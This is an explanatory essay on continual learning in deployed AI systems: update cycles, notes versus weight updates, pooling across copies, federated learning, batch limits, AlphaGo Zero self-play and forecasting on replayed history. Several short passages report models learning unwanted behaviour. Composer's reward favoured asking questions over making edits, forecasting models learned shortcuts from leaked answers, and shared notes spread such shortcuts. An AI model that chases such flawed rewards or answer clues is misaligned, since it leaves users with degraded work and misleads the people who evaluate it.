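Jackson and colleagues write in their account of Tab that most providers release a new named model every few months instead of updating one throughout the day. For the largest developers, the gap in 2026 has been about two or three months. References in *Continual Learning Bench*, by Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), date Google's Gemini 3 Flash to December 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to March 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to February 2026 and Claude Opus 4.7 to April. Claude Fable 5 followed in June. These models differ in size and price, so the successor to a particular model may take longer to arrive.

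The slower schedule leaves time for evaluation, and in medicine a regulator may have to approve an update first. It also allows much bigger changes, as Cursor's releases show. Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026 (Willison, 2026) and Composer 2.5 in May (Chowdhry, 2026, in *Cursor*). Nearly 300 five-hour cycles would fit into those two months. Between the two releases, the score rose from 61.7% to 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at the command line, and from 52.2% to 63.2% on CursorBench's harder tasks.

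The improvement in those scores looks much larger than the few per cent in the A/B test, although they are not on the same scale as surviving edits or annoyed replies. The improvement also took far more work. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases: further pre-training to add knowledge and coding ability, then large-scale reinforcement learning. For Composer 2.5, the company used 25 times as many artificial practice tasks as for Composer 2. So far, the frequent updates seem to have refined the model's behaviour with users, while the long training runs produced most of the new ability. If so, five-hour cycles give Cursor less of an advantage over a competitor with a two-month cycle than the difference in iteration speed suggests.

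Records of use can also feed the slow cycle. Cursor and SpaceX's AI unit trained a joint model, Grok 4.5, on what Cursor called "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", as Canadian Lawyer reported in *SpaceXAI collaborates with AI coding startup on legal-focused artificial intelligence model*. The data covered users' interactions with code and software tools. Lessons learned this way reach users later than those from the five-hour loop, but they go into an entirely new model.

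### Updating weights, keeping notes or reading more

A developer can also leave the weights alone and change what the model reads while it works. This text, called the context, includes the model's instructions, the conversation so far and any files it has opened. The developer can keep the whole history of past work in the context, or have the model write notes after each task and then load all of them or retrieve the ones that seem relevant. Notes take effect at once, and a person can read a bad note and delete it, which is much harder with a lesson spread across billions of weights.

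Interconnects predicted in 2025 that longer contexts and better retrieval would produce something indistinguishable from continual learning. It was replying to Patel's complaint that models do not improve on the job as employees do. All of the site's writing came to an estimated 500,000 tokens, which would already fit in the context of some models. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) is less optimistic, pointing out that stored notes go out of date and poor ones accumulate, so a memory system must also learn what to throw away.

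Long notes also take a lot of computation to reread. If a model adds 100 words of notes after each task and reads all its notes before the next, it reads about 50 million words over 1,000 tasks and about 5 billion over 10,000, so ten times as many tasks require a hundred times as much reading. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) identifies this quadratic growth and suggests letting the store of notes grow while the model reads only a small part at a time.

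Asawa and colleagues compared long contexts with notes in the frontier models of spring 2026. They created sequences of related tasks in six fields. Each sequence had a hidden pattern that the model could discover only by working through the tasks. In one sequence, the model answered 40 questions about a database whose tables and columns had obscure names. A model that remembered what the names meant would need fewer queries to answer later questions. Halfway through, a reorganisation of the database made some of that knowledge wrong.

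To separate learning from existing ability, the researchers ran each system twice, once with its past experience and once starting afresh on every task. They reported the difference as a share of the possible improvement over the fresh-start score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context did best, gaining 25.4%, compared with 18.2% when it used a notepad. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% at $18.40 per run with its full history, but 8.6% at $62.80 with an elaborate "playbook" of lessons. Another memory system matched full history at about the same cost. Models often kept their early conclusions even after feedback had shown them to be wrong, a failing that Kahneman and Klein would recognise in human experts.

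In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested updates to the weights, which that benchmark did not cover. They gave a small Google model, Gemma4-E4B, a stream of 1,800 AI research tasks or 2,000 office tasks, with one response from a simulated user after each. They then scored it on 200 new tasks of the same type.

| Method | What changes | Research score | Office score |
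|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Nothing | 21.3 | 40.2 |
| EvoSkill | Written notes on skills | 26.9 | 40.9 |
| CASCADE | A store of successful past cases | 24.9 | 45.6 |
| REINFORCE++ | Weights, from one attempt per task | 37.0 | 44.5 |
| Self-Rewarded Exploration | Weights, from seven extra attempts per task | 41.2 | 46.8 |

Weight updates led by a wide margin on research tasks. On office tasks the margins were small, and the store of past cases beat the simpler way of updating weights. The best method, which Tan and colleagues designed, gets more out of each piece of feedback. After the user responds, the model retries the task seven times in saved copies of the files. A frozen copy of the original model scores the attempts, guided by the user's response, and training favours the higher-scoring ones.

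The frozen copy tends to give scores that are too high, but training uses only the differences between attempts, so any overestimate shared equally by all seven cancels out. If the remaining error in each score is at most ε, the top-scoring attempt is at most 2ε worse than the best one. Extra attempts are therefore worth making when the best of seven beats a single attempt by more than 2ε on average. The model's average on seven tests of general ability stayed at about 53, so the weight updates did not cause noticeable forgetting.

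Updating a model's weights does not guarantee an advantage. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Sleep-Time Training*, retrained small models overnight on the day's work for one invented user with consistent preferences. After three nights, the smallest model scored 40.8, compared with 20.9 and 20.6 for two memory systems and 21.8 for a rival method that also updated the weights. Much of the difference probably came from better training data, since a stronger model corrected the day's mistakes and the system checked that the corrections worked before training on them. The nightly training took 1.5 to 2.6 hours on eight specialised chips, which is practical overnight but expensive for one person's assistant. The experiment covered only four simulated days, so it provides little evidence about months of updates.

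The favourable results for weight updates all come from small models, which may be unusually bad at using notes. Tan and colleagues found that their models often didn't open the relevant skill file and sometimes failed to follow advice already in the prompt. Frontier models follow instructions much more reliably, so notes could work better for them. None of these experiments compares the two approaches in a frontier model, so they don't settle Interconnects' prediction.

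Developers can combine written notes with retraining. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), small models played two text-based puzzle games without being told the rules. The models wrote down lessons from their games, and their success rate rose until the notes had filled much of the context and further notes stopped helping. The researchers then trained the models to act as if they had the notes, removed the notes and started another round. Each round began from a higher level than the last. By the third, one model's answers were about 30% shorter than at the start because it no longer had to work out the rules. Training on the current model's own answers also caused less forgetting than training on answers from another source.

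## How copies of an AI system pool what they learn

People usually have to put what they have learned into words, which others then have to interpret. Copies of an AI model can skip both steps because their weights are identical. A change that helps one copy has the same effect in all the others, and a developer can combine what many copies have learned with simple arithmetic. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made this argument in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023) and thought it explained why chatbots "can learn thousands of times more than any one person".

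Hinton traces the difference to hardware. Any suitable computer gives the same results from the same weights, so a model can run on thousands of machines and outlast all of them. The connections in a brain work only with that brain's neurons, so the knowledge in them dies with the brain. A student can't copy a teacher's connections, so they have to learn by imitating what the teacher says and does, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

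### Averaging the changes

Each copy sees different data, and an algorithm calculates how that copy's weights should change to fit them. The copies exchange these changes and average them. Every copy then applies the average, which makes them all identical again. With K copies, the rule for each weight is

new weight = old weight + (change 1 + change 2 + … + change K) / K

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in each of four copies, and the changes computed from their data are +0.04, +0.02, −0.01 and +0.03. The average change is +0.02, so the weight becomes 0.52 in all four.

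Developers already train large models by spreading the examples over many chips and averaging the changes that each copy calculates. If every copy starts from the same weights and calculates one change from an equal share of the examples, the average is exactly the change that a single copy would have calculated from all of them. If the copies train separately for many steps, their weights diverge, and averaging them only approximates training one copy on all the examples. Averaging usually fails for models that started from different random weights, because they store similar knowledge in different places.

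Hinton also compares how much information the two methods carry. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they average their changes. A sentence carries roughly 100 bits, according to *geoffrey hinton ai and our future*, a summary of one of his lectures. One exchange would therefore carry as much information as ten billion sentences. A person saying one sentence every five seconds would need about 1,600 years to say that many.

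This comparison counts the numbers that the copies send, which may contain far less information about the world than their quantity suggests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers tasks so long that a model writes more than a million tokens before it learns whether it has succeeded. Learning this provides less than one bit of information per million tokens. If a million copies each attempted such a task, their results would contain less than a million bits, or about 10,000 sentences by Hinton's measure. The copies would learn more if they also trained on what they read during the task.

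### Federated learning

Copies of a model can pool what they learn without anyone collecting the data in one place. In federated learning, a server sends the current model to many devices, each device trains its copy on its own data, and the server combines the changes into a new version for all the devices. Cursor, by contrast, collects usage records and trains on them centrally.

Google uses federated learning for Gboard, its phone keyboard, which suggests the next word as someone types. The raw text stays on the user's phone (*Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, 2023). Xu's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Google Research, 2024) dates the first demonstration to 2017 and reports more than 30 Gboard models trained this way, in at least seven languages and 15 countries. Xu and Zhang's *Synthetic and federated* (2025) reports that adding artificial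 data can improve both small and large models.

A change to the weights can still reveal something about what a person typed, so Google adds a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much including one user's data can affect the result of training. With that data included, the probability of any result can be at most e^ε times what it would be without it, plus a tiny allowance, δ. Researchers generally regard an ε of 1 as strong protection and an ε of 10 as reasonable. Google Research reported values from 0.994 to 13.69 for different Gboard models, which correspond to factors of about 2.7 and 880,000.

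A strong guarantee also limits what the model can learn. If no single user can noticeably change the model, it can't learn something that only one user knows. That hardly matters for a keyboard, which mostly needs to learn words many people type, but it would matter a great deal for an AI system meant to learn from unusual cases.

### A million days of experience in one day

In 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt used Hinton's argument to forecast how quickly a large model might learn in 2030. He expected that roughly a million or more copies could learn in parallel at the speed of human thought, which he took to be 380 words a minute. Together, a million copies would gain a million days of experience every day, or about 2,740 years, which he rounded to 2,500.

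Steinhardt estimated the number of copies from computing power and checked it against the number of users. He expected the developer's training run to use enough computation for 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. If the run lasted 1.2 years, the same machines could then run 1.5 million copies at once. ChatGPT had 13 million daily users in January 2023, and Steinhardt guessed that together they received about 50,000 days' worth of text. About twenty times as many users would receive a million days' worth.

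A million parallel days are very different from 2,500 consecutive years, though the forecast may be right about the total. In the estimate based on users, 250 million people would each receive less than six minutes of text a day. The million days would consist of short conversations, and few copies would follow a patient through an illness or a building from the first drawings to completion.

No copy can build on what another copy learned until the next update. A doctor who finds on Monday that a treatment doesn't work can try another on Tuesday and a third on Wednesday. If the developer updates the model once a day, a million copies could all spend Monday finding out that the same treatment doesn't work. With Cursor's five-hour update cycle, the copies could take four or five steps a day, each building on the last. More copies provide more evidence at each step, but the number of steps depends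 on the time between updates.

### How much one update can use

Steinhardt recognised that his forecast depended on whether a model can make good use of so much parallel data. A batch is the set of examples used in one update. A larger batch gives a more reliable estimate of how the weights should change, much as a larger opinion poll better predicts an election. Once the estimate is good enough, more examples add little. The critical batch size is the point where returns start to fall sharply.

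Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, use a standard formula for the cost of exceeding it. To reach a given level of performance with batches of size B, a model needs

data = minimum data × (1 + B / critical batch size)

Dividing the data by B gives the number of updates:

updates = minimum updates × (1 + critical batch size / B)

| Batch size, compared with the critical size | Data needed, compared with the minimum | Updates needed, compared with the minimum |
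|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.1 times | 11 times |
| Equal | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10 times | 11 times | 1.1 times |
| 100 times | 101 times | 1.01 times |

Increasing the batch from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size cuts the number of updates by more than four fifths and needs less than twice the data. Another tenfold increase cuts the updates by less than half and needs more than five times the data. Learning a skill takes a minimum number of updates, however many copies contribute. If that minimum is 1,000 and each loop takes five hours, the model needs at least 208 days. A developer with plenty of copies can therefore gain more from shortening the loop than from adding copies.

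Recent measurements put the limit quite high for models that learn to predict text. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) resumed training two language models from various saved points, using several batch sizes, to find the largest batch that did no noticeable harm. This critical size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. It was similar for the two models, which had 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Bergsma and colleagues also found that model size made little difference, but that the critical batch size grew roughly with the square root of the amount of training data. A hundred times as much data would therefore allow batches about ten times as large. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found almost no loss of performance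 with batches of up to 2 million tokens in a training run of 10.4 billion tokens.

Steinhardt used an older method that estimates the critical batch size from the amount of noise in the updates. Merrill and colleagues found this method unreliable and its estimates several orders of magnitude too low, so the correction makes his forecast more plausible. At his assumed speed, a million copies would process about 730 billion tokens a day, enough for 43,000 batches of 17 million tokens each. A developer training a model to predict text could use those batches one after another.

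Reinforcement learning is more difficult, because it works best with data from the current version of the model. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 30 billion weights on mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem. Batches of 64 to 1,024 problems produced about the same improvement per answer, but this pattern did not hold at 2,048 and 4,096 problems. Even with the smaller batches, the researchers had to adjust how far each update moved the weights. When they doubled the batch size without this adjustment, the model needed 67% more answers to reach the same score.

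The limit in this experiment was somewhere between 8,192 and 16,384 answers per update. With the same limit, if a million copies each finished one task an hour, a developer would have to update the model every 30 to 60 seconds to get the full benefit of every task. The limit will differ for other tasks and should be higher when feedback is noisier. Still, a million copies could easily produce experience faster than reinforcement learning can use it.

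### One model learning every job

Patel's "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" is the most ambitious version of the argument for pooling. Copies of one model would work throughout the economy, learn from their jobs as people do, and merge their lessons, so a single model would be learning almost every job in the world. Patel thinks this could happen even if AI systems never start designing much better successors. In June 2025, he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a human.

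Patel's main reservation is that models need far more examples than people do. A person has heard and read about 200 million words by adulthood, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. This difference of up to a millionfold could cancel out much of the benefit of having a million copies. Larger models would not close the gap, because under a standard formula even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth of the data to perform as well.

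Evolution gave people a head start that this comparison leaves out, because it shaped the brain long before anyone learned to read. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to hold anything like a trained model's weights. He also points out that an educated person needs far fewer examples than a trained model to learn another programming language.

Models learn much more efficiently from text in their context than from training. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel calculates that the large model Llama 3 70B stores about 35 million times as much information per token in its working memory as training leaves in its weights. But working memory grows with every token, and the developer can't expand it forever. Moving a lesson into the weights loses this efficiency. Patel thinks this is why successful products, such as Cursor's Tab,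 have had to learn the same thing from millions of users.

Many lessons at work are too specific for that. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel objected that the training would have to fit the way the biologist's laboratory prepared its slides, and that her job contained many other small tasks like this one.

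Averaging could even make such lessons harmful. Suppose faint dots are usually cells in one laboratory and usually dirt in another. The two laboratories' data would push the same weights in opposite directions, and the average might suit neither. A shared model could learn both rules only if it could also identify which laboratory each image came from.

Many companies would also object to sharing their lessons with competitors. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) notes that AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. It suggests training a separate model for each company. This would protect trade secrets, but each model would learn more slowly than a pooled one. Forethought nevertheless expects future AI systems to learn from as few examples as people do. If they do, it thinks that recording 1,000 people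 in a job for four months, which would provide more than 300 years of experience, would be enough to teach a model the skills that workers in that job share.

Patel thinks one possible solution is to train a model on the lessons of a long work session, much as Dong and colleagues did with their game-playing models' notes. He also likes a suggestion by the researcher Beren Millidge, in which specialised agents would do the work and a central model would periodically absorb what they had learned. He imagines early versions of on-the-job learning by the end of 2027, although in December 2025 he thought matching humans might take another five to ten years.

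### Rare cases and the millionth copy

Patel expects returns to diminish as the number of copies grows. The first 1,000 copies working as consultants would each learn a lot, the next 1,000 would learn less, and the millionth might learn nothing important that the others hadn't. He suggests that the improvement might follow a power law. In a hypothetical case where each doubling of the number of copies removes 10% of the remaining errors, 1,000 copies would remove about 65% of the errors a single copy makes. Going from 1,000 to a million would remove only another 23% of those errors.

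A reader replying on the Dwarkesh Podcast site concedes that consulting may have few surprises left after so many copies have done it, but argues that research and physical work have many more. In those jobs, even the billionth copy might see something important that the others had missed.

Running many copies of an AI system helps with finding rare cases. Someone who works 250 days a year for 40 years has only a 1% chance of meeting a problem that arises once in a million working days. A million copies would meet it about once a day. Learning from it is harder, because averaging the changes from a million copies shrinks each one to a millionth of its original size. A developer could collect such cases and train on them repeatedly, but would first have to recognise that they were important. Rare cases therefore add the most value where mistakes are serious and easy to spot.

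### Sharing written experience

Copies can also share a rare lesson by writing it down. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) showed that this works even between models with completely different weights. Its two models worked as customer service agents for a simulated bank. One was Mistral Large, which companies can run on their own machines, and the other was Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model from Anthropic. Each model attempted 97 tasks four times and could search about 700 documents on the bank's policies. A third model played the customers, and an attempt succeeded only if the bank's records ended up exactly right.

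After each conversation, the agent wrote a rule for what to do in a particular situation. If it had failed, it received the correct sequence of actions before writing the rule. The researchers then gave each model all of the other's notes and didn't let it add to them.

| Model | No notes | Own notes, all four attempts | Own notes, fourth attempt | Other model's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 17.0% | 23.7% | 28.9% |
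| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 39.7% | 49.5% | 31.4% |

Both models did better with the other's notes than with none. Mistral Large even did better with Claude's notes than with its own. Mistral had no notes of its own at the start, so the fairest comparison is with its fourth attempt, which reduces the advantage to about five percentage points. Claude gained less from Mistral's notes, probably because Mistral had solved only seven tasks that Claude never solved alone, while Claude had solved 49 that Mistral had never solved.

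The models' notes covered the same 97 tasks they were tested on, although the simulated customers behaved somewhat differently each time. Lessons from one task did little to help with another. When an agent first attempted one of the later tasks, its notes already covered most of the earlier ones, yet first attempts succeeded about as often as they did without notes. Tablan and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the memory system, ran each condition only once and in a single field. The experiment is good evidence that models can share solutions to recurring problems, but much weaker evidence that pooling notes makes them better at new ones.

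### When every copy makes the same mistake

Shared notes can spread bad habits as well as good ones. Tablan and colleagues cite earlier research in which one model's notes made another perform worse than it did with no notes, because the notes included shortcuts that suited only the model that wrote them. They also point out that a rule general enough to help another model can fail in a situation that only looks similar to those where it works.

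Averaging weight changes reduces the effect of errors that only a few copies receive. If one copy in a thousand receives false feedback, its change counts for only a thousandth of the average. But averaging does not correct an error in the feedback that all the copies receive. When Composer's reward favoured asking questions over making risky edits, more copies would have produced a more precise estimate of a weight change that taught the wrong behaviour.

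A fault in an update reaches every user. Suppose a physician misses a diagnosis in 2% of cases. If a second physician had the same miss rate and their errors were independent, both would miss it in one case in 2,500. Two copies of a model that receive the same records will usually make the same mistake, so the second opinion adds almost nothing. Physicians' errors are not fully independent either, because they share textbooks and training, but their different experience gives a patient some protection.

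Bad advice spreads through a profession as slowly as other knowledge, and some members never adopt it, so their results can expose the problem. AI developers can get a similar benefit by giving a new version to a small share of users and comparing its results with the old version's. This slows iteration, especially if harm takes months to appear. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* warns that a system that keeps learning can also leak information or become impossible to audit, and argues that businesses need to be able to inspect and reverse what it learns. A developer can restore the old weights everywhere within hours, but someone has to notice the fault first, which is harder when every copy has it and no older version is still in use for comparison.

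## Practice in simulation and on replayed history

Most of a learning loop can be spent waiting for results, as with Epic's predictions of death within a year. Developers can avoid some of the wait by having a model practise where results come sooner. They can simulate the task, as when a program learns a game by playing against itself. They can also replay history by asking a model to predict past events without showing it how they turned out.

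### Self-play in Go

People have played the board game Go for thousands of years and passed on what they learned in proverbs, books and standard sequences of moves. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo first learned by imitating human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned through self-play, playing both sides of every game and using the results to improve.

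Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the loop in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A neural network takes in the board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search algorithm uses the network to explore 1,600 lines of play, which takes about 0.4 seconds and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. After the game, training shifts the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search favoured, and its estimates towards the actual winner. The improved network then makes the search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from. A new version replaces the best one so far only if it wins more than 55% of 400 games against it.

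AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. At 25,000 games per round, it completed about 200 rounds, or one every 22 minutes. After 36 hours, it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. This network won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a program that had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero played these matches against other programs, not people, but the margins leave little doubt that it had become stronger than any human professional.

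AlphaGo Zero needed far more practice than any person. Someone who played two games a day for 40 years would finish about 29,000 games, and AlphaGo Zero played nearly 170 times that many in three days. It also learned in a different order. Beginners learn early about "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in training.

The researchers trained a second network of the same design to predict experts' moves. At first it was stronger than the self-taught program, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours, even though the second network remained better at predicting what professionals would play. Learning from experts produced a good player quickly, while self-play could keep producing stronger opponents.

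The three days include only training time, and DeepMind had been working on its Go programs for years. Two improvements to the network's design each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The researchers trained the different designs on the same set of games, so these gains came from better methods, not more practice. Search during play mattered even more. The final network was rated 3,055 without it and 5,185 with it.

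Go suits self-play unusually well. The rules are exact, so a computer can work out the result of any move, and both players can see the whole board. Every game produces a winner within minutes, and the program can start another immediately. DeepMind still had to adjust the rules slightly. The usual human scoring rules can fail if play stops before the borders are settled, so self-play used scoring rules that a computer can always apply. DeepMind also cut off any game that reached 722 moves.

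Most importantly, a simulated game of Go is the same as a real one, so whatever the program learns in simulation works in real play. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would help with other "structured problems", such as protein folding and the search for new materials, but simulations in those fields can be wrong.

### Scoring a forecast

Nobody can simulate an election as exactly as a game of Go, but there are records of past elections. To learn from them, a model needs a score for each forecast. Marking each forecast right or wrong is too crude, because a forecaster who gave an event a 70% chance was not simply wrong if it didn't happen.

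The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. The last column shows the average score for different forecasts over many events that each have a true chance of 70%.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
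|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Forecasters get the best average score by reporting their true beliefs. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules, and they suit training because a model can't improve its average by exaggerating. Always answering 50% on yes-or-no questions gives a score of 0.25, which is a useful benchmark.

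A forecaster needs both calibration and refinement to get a good Brier score. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Refinement is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) compared four AI systems on about 1,400 questions and found that one based on Grok 4.20 was the best calibrated but had the worst Brier score. They compare that system to a meteorologist who never looks at a radar and always gives London's average chance of rain.

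### Training on questions with known answers

A human forecaster who predicts an event two months away must wait two months for feedback. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) removed this wait by training Qwen3-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion weights, on events that had already happened.

For each question, the researchers picked a date in the past and collected news articles published up to then. An automated process used only those articles to write a yes-or-no question that would be settled days or weeks later. The model received the question and earlier news, reasoned about them and gave a probability. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used later news to establish what had happened, without access to the forecasts. The researchers discarded questions it could not settle with confidence.

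The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result. This is another proper scoring rule, and it penalises confident mistakes more than the Brier score does. A forecast of 80% scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't. The model made four attempts at each question, and training favoured those that scored above their average. On a single question, this can reward overconfidence. If an event with a 30% chance happens, the attempt that gave it the highest probability gets the most credit, and only training on many questions corrects the error.

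The training set had 5,120 questions, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. At 32 questions per update, the model went through seven months of news in 160 updates. The researchers then tested it on 500 new questions of the same kind and on 293 that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

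| Model | Brier, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Same model, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

On the Metaculus questions, training improved the Brier score by 27% and halved the calibration error. The trained model also beat a model seven times its size. But the smaller model's score before training, 0.247, was hardly better than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Some of the gain probably came from learning how much confidence to express, which is easier than learning to understand politics or economics.

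The later *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports this interpretation. It let the model search a collection of dated news for evidence, and turned 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket into 3,965 exercises by having the model forecast each event on several dates. On questions from March to May 2026, the Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. These scores are higher than Turtel's because many questions had more than two possible answers and the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all of them. Spreading the probability evenly over the answers would have scored 0.771.

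Ye and colleagues then separated finding evidence from turning it into probabilities by giving different models the same articles. Articles found by the trained model improved other models' scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities.

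Training on several dates per event also helped. A version trained on only one date per event scored 0.668, and the difference was greatest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. Even after training, ALPHABET was less accurate than the crowd forecasts for the same questions. Whether AI systems can match the best human forecasters has to be tested in live tournaments, where nobody yet knows the answers.

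### Leakage

Replaying history works only if the model doesn't already know what happened. Leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the model. Leakage makes the model look better than it is in a test, and during training it can teach the model to look for clues to the answer instead of forecasting.

A model tested on past events may have learned the outcomes in training. Liptay and colleagues used questions from October 2025 about events up to the end of that year. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, appeared to use knowledge of later events, so a fair comparison could not include it.

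Search engines can also leak later information. A search limited to articles from before a certain date can still return a page that the publisher has since updated, and the ranking may reflect later events. Liptay and colleagues avoid this by saving about 10,000 web pages for each question when it is asked. An AI system can search these pages but not the live web. Researchers can then test a new system on the same questions in hours instead of waiting two months for new results. They can also run the same system repeatedly. On 38% of 200 difficult questions, eight runs of one system disagreed about whether the event was more likely than not.

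A question written in hindsight can also give away its answer. Asking who will succeed a minister, for example, reveals that the minister is about to leave. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* because they generated questions from articles that reported the results. One question was who would become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. They had a second model check the questions and rewrite revealing phrases, then discarded any that still contained the answer. Only 52,183 of about 745,000 candidate questions passed all the checks. When the researchers did not remove the leaks, training made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned shortcuts.

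Turtel and colleagues may not have fully excluded leakage. They state that their training events took place after the model's knowledge ended, and their test questions start in February 2025. But Chandak and colleagues point out that Qwen3 has no official knowledge cutoff, gives inconsistent answers when asked for one, and was released only in April 2025, so they used events from May onwards for their own test. Any leaked knowledge would also have helped the untrained Qwen3-32B, so it is unlikely to explain the entire improvement. ALPHABET's training is safer in this respect because all of its events came after its starting model was released.

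### What replay cannot speed up

To avoid leakage, a model can only practise on events from after its knowledge ends, and that period is often just months long. When developers release a model with more recent knowledge, some of the old questions become useless for it. Developers can replay the available months quickly, but new history accumulates only in real time. The short period also rules out practice on long-range forecasts, since a ten-year forecast can't be tested on seven months of events.

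In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on questions about the next day instead of replayed history. Each evening, the models forecast answers to 500 questions, and the following evening the system looked up the answers and updated the weights. Leakage was impossible because the events hadn't happened yet. Forecasts generally improved over eight days, but the researchers had to discard about 36% of the questions because the answers weren't available on time. At that rate, the system would need about 16 days to collect as many usable questions as Turtel and colleagues had, and it could not learn at all from questions that take a month to settle.

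A further limit of replay is that it shows only what followed from the choices people actually made, whereas in self-play AlphaGo Zero could try a different move and see where it led. This hardly matters for forecasting, since a prediction rarely changes the event, but it matters a great deal to someone learning to run a company. The records of a firm that raised its prices cannot show what would have happened if it had lowered them.

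### Checkable tasks and repeatable tasks

AI developers have made fast progress on mathematics and programming partly because a computer can check the results. In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning a model can attempt it many times in parallel from the same starting point. A developer can give a thousand copies of a model the same unfinished program, let each try to add a missing feature, and reward the attempts that pass the tests.

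His example of a task with only the first property is computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software and websites by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Checking whether an Amazon order went through is easy, but a thousand copies of a model can't practise on the same checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them. Patel thought this was an underrated reason computer use had improved so slowly, along with a shortage of training data and the large amount of input a model must process to handle video. He expected fast progress once AI systems could build accurate copies of common websites to practise on.

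Later results have made the example out of date, at least for short tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August on OSWorld-Verified, a test made up mostly of tasks that take a person a few minutes. The human score listed by gentic.news is 72.4%, although this is a frozen baseline.

Longer tasks are harder. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the model has to file an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records, and a new email changes the task partway through. At first, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% of the available points but finished only 20.6% of the tasks. In later results, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% of the points on the tasks that work offline. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 with 77.9% of the points and 41.7% of tasks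 finished, though Anthropic had modified some tasks and their grading. The pace is no longer slow, but most tasks still end with something wrong or missing.

*OSWorld 2.0* takes the approach Patel suggested. It uses its own versions of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat, partly to avoid bot blocking, and makes them available for others to use. These results are consistent with his explanation but don't confirm it, because none of them shows how much of the models' improvement came from practice on such copies.

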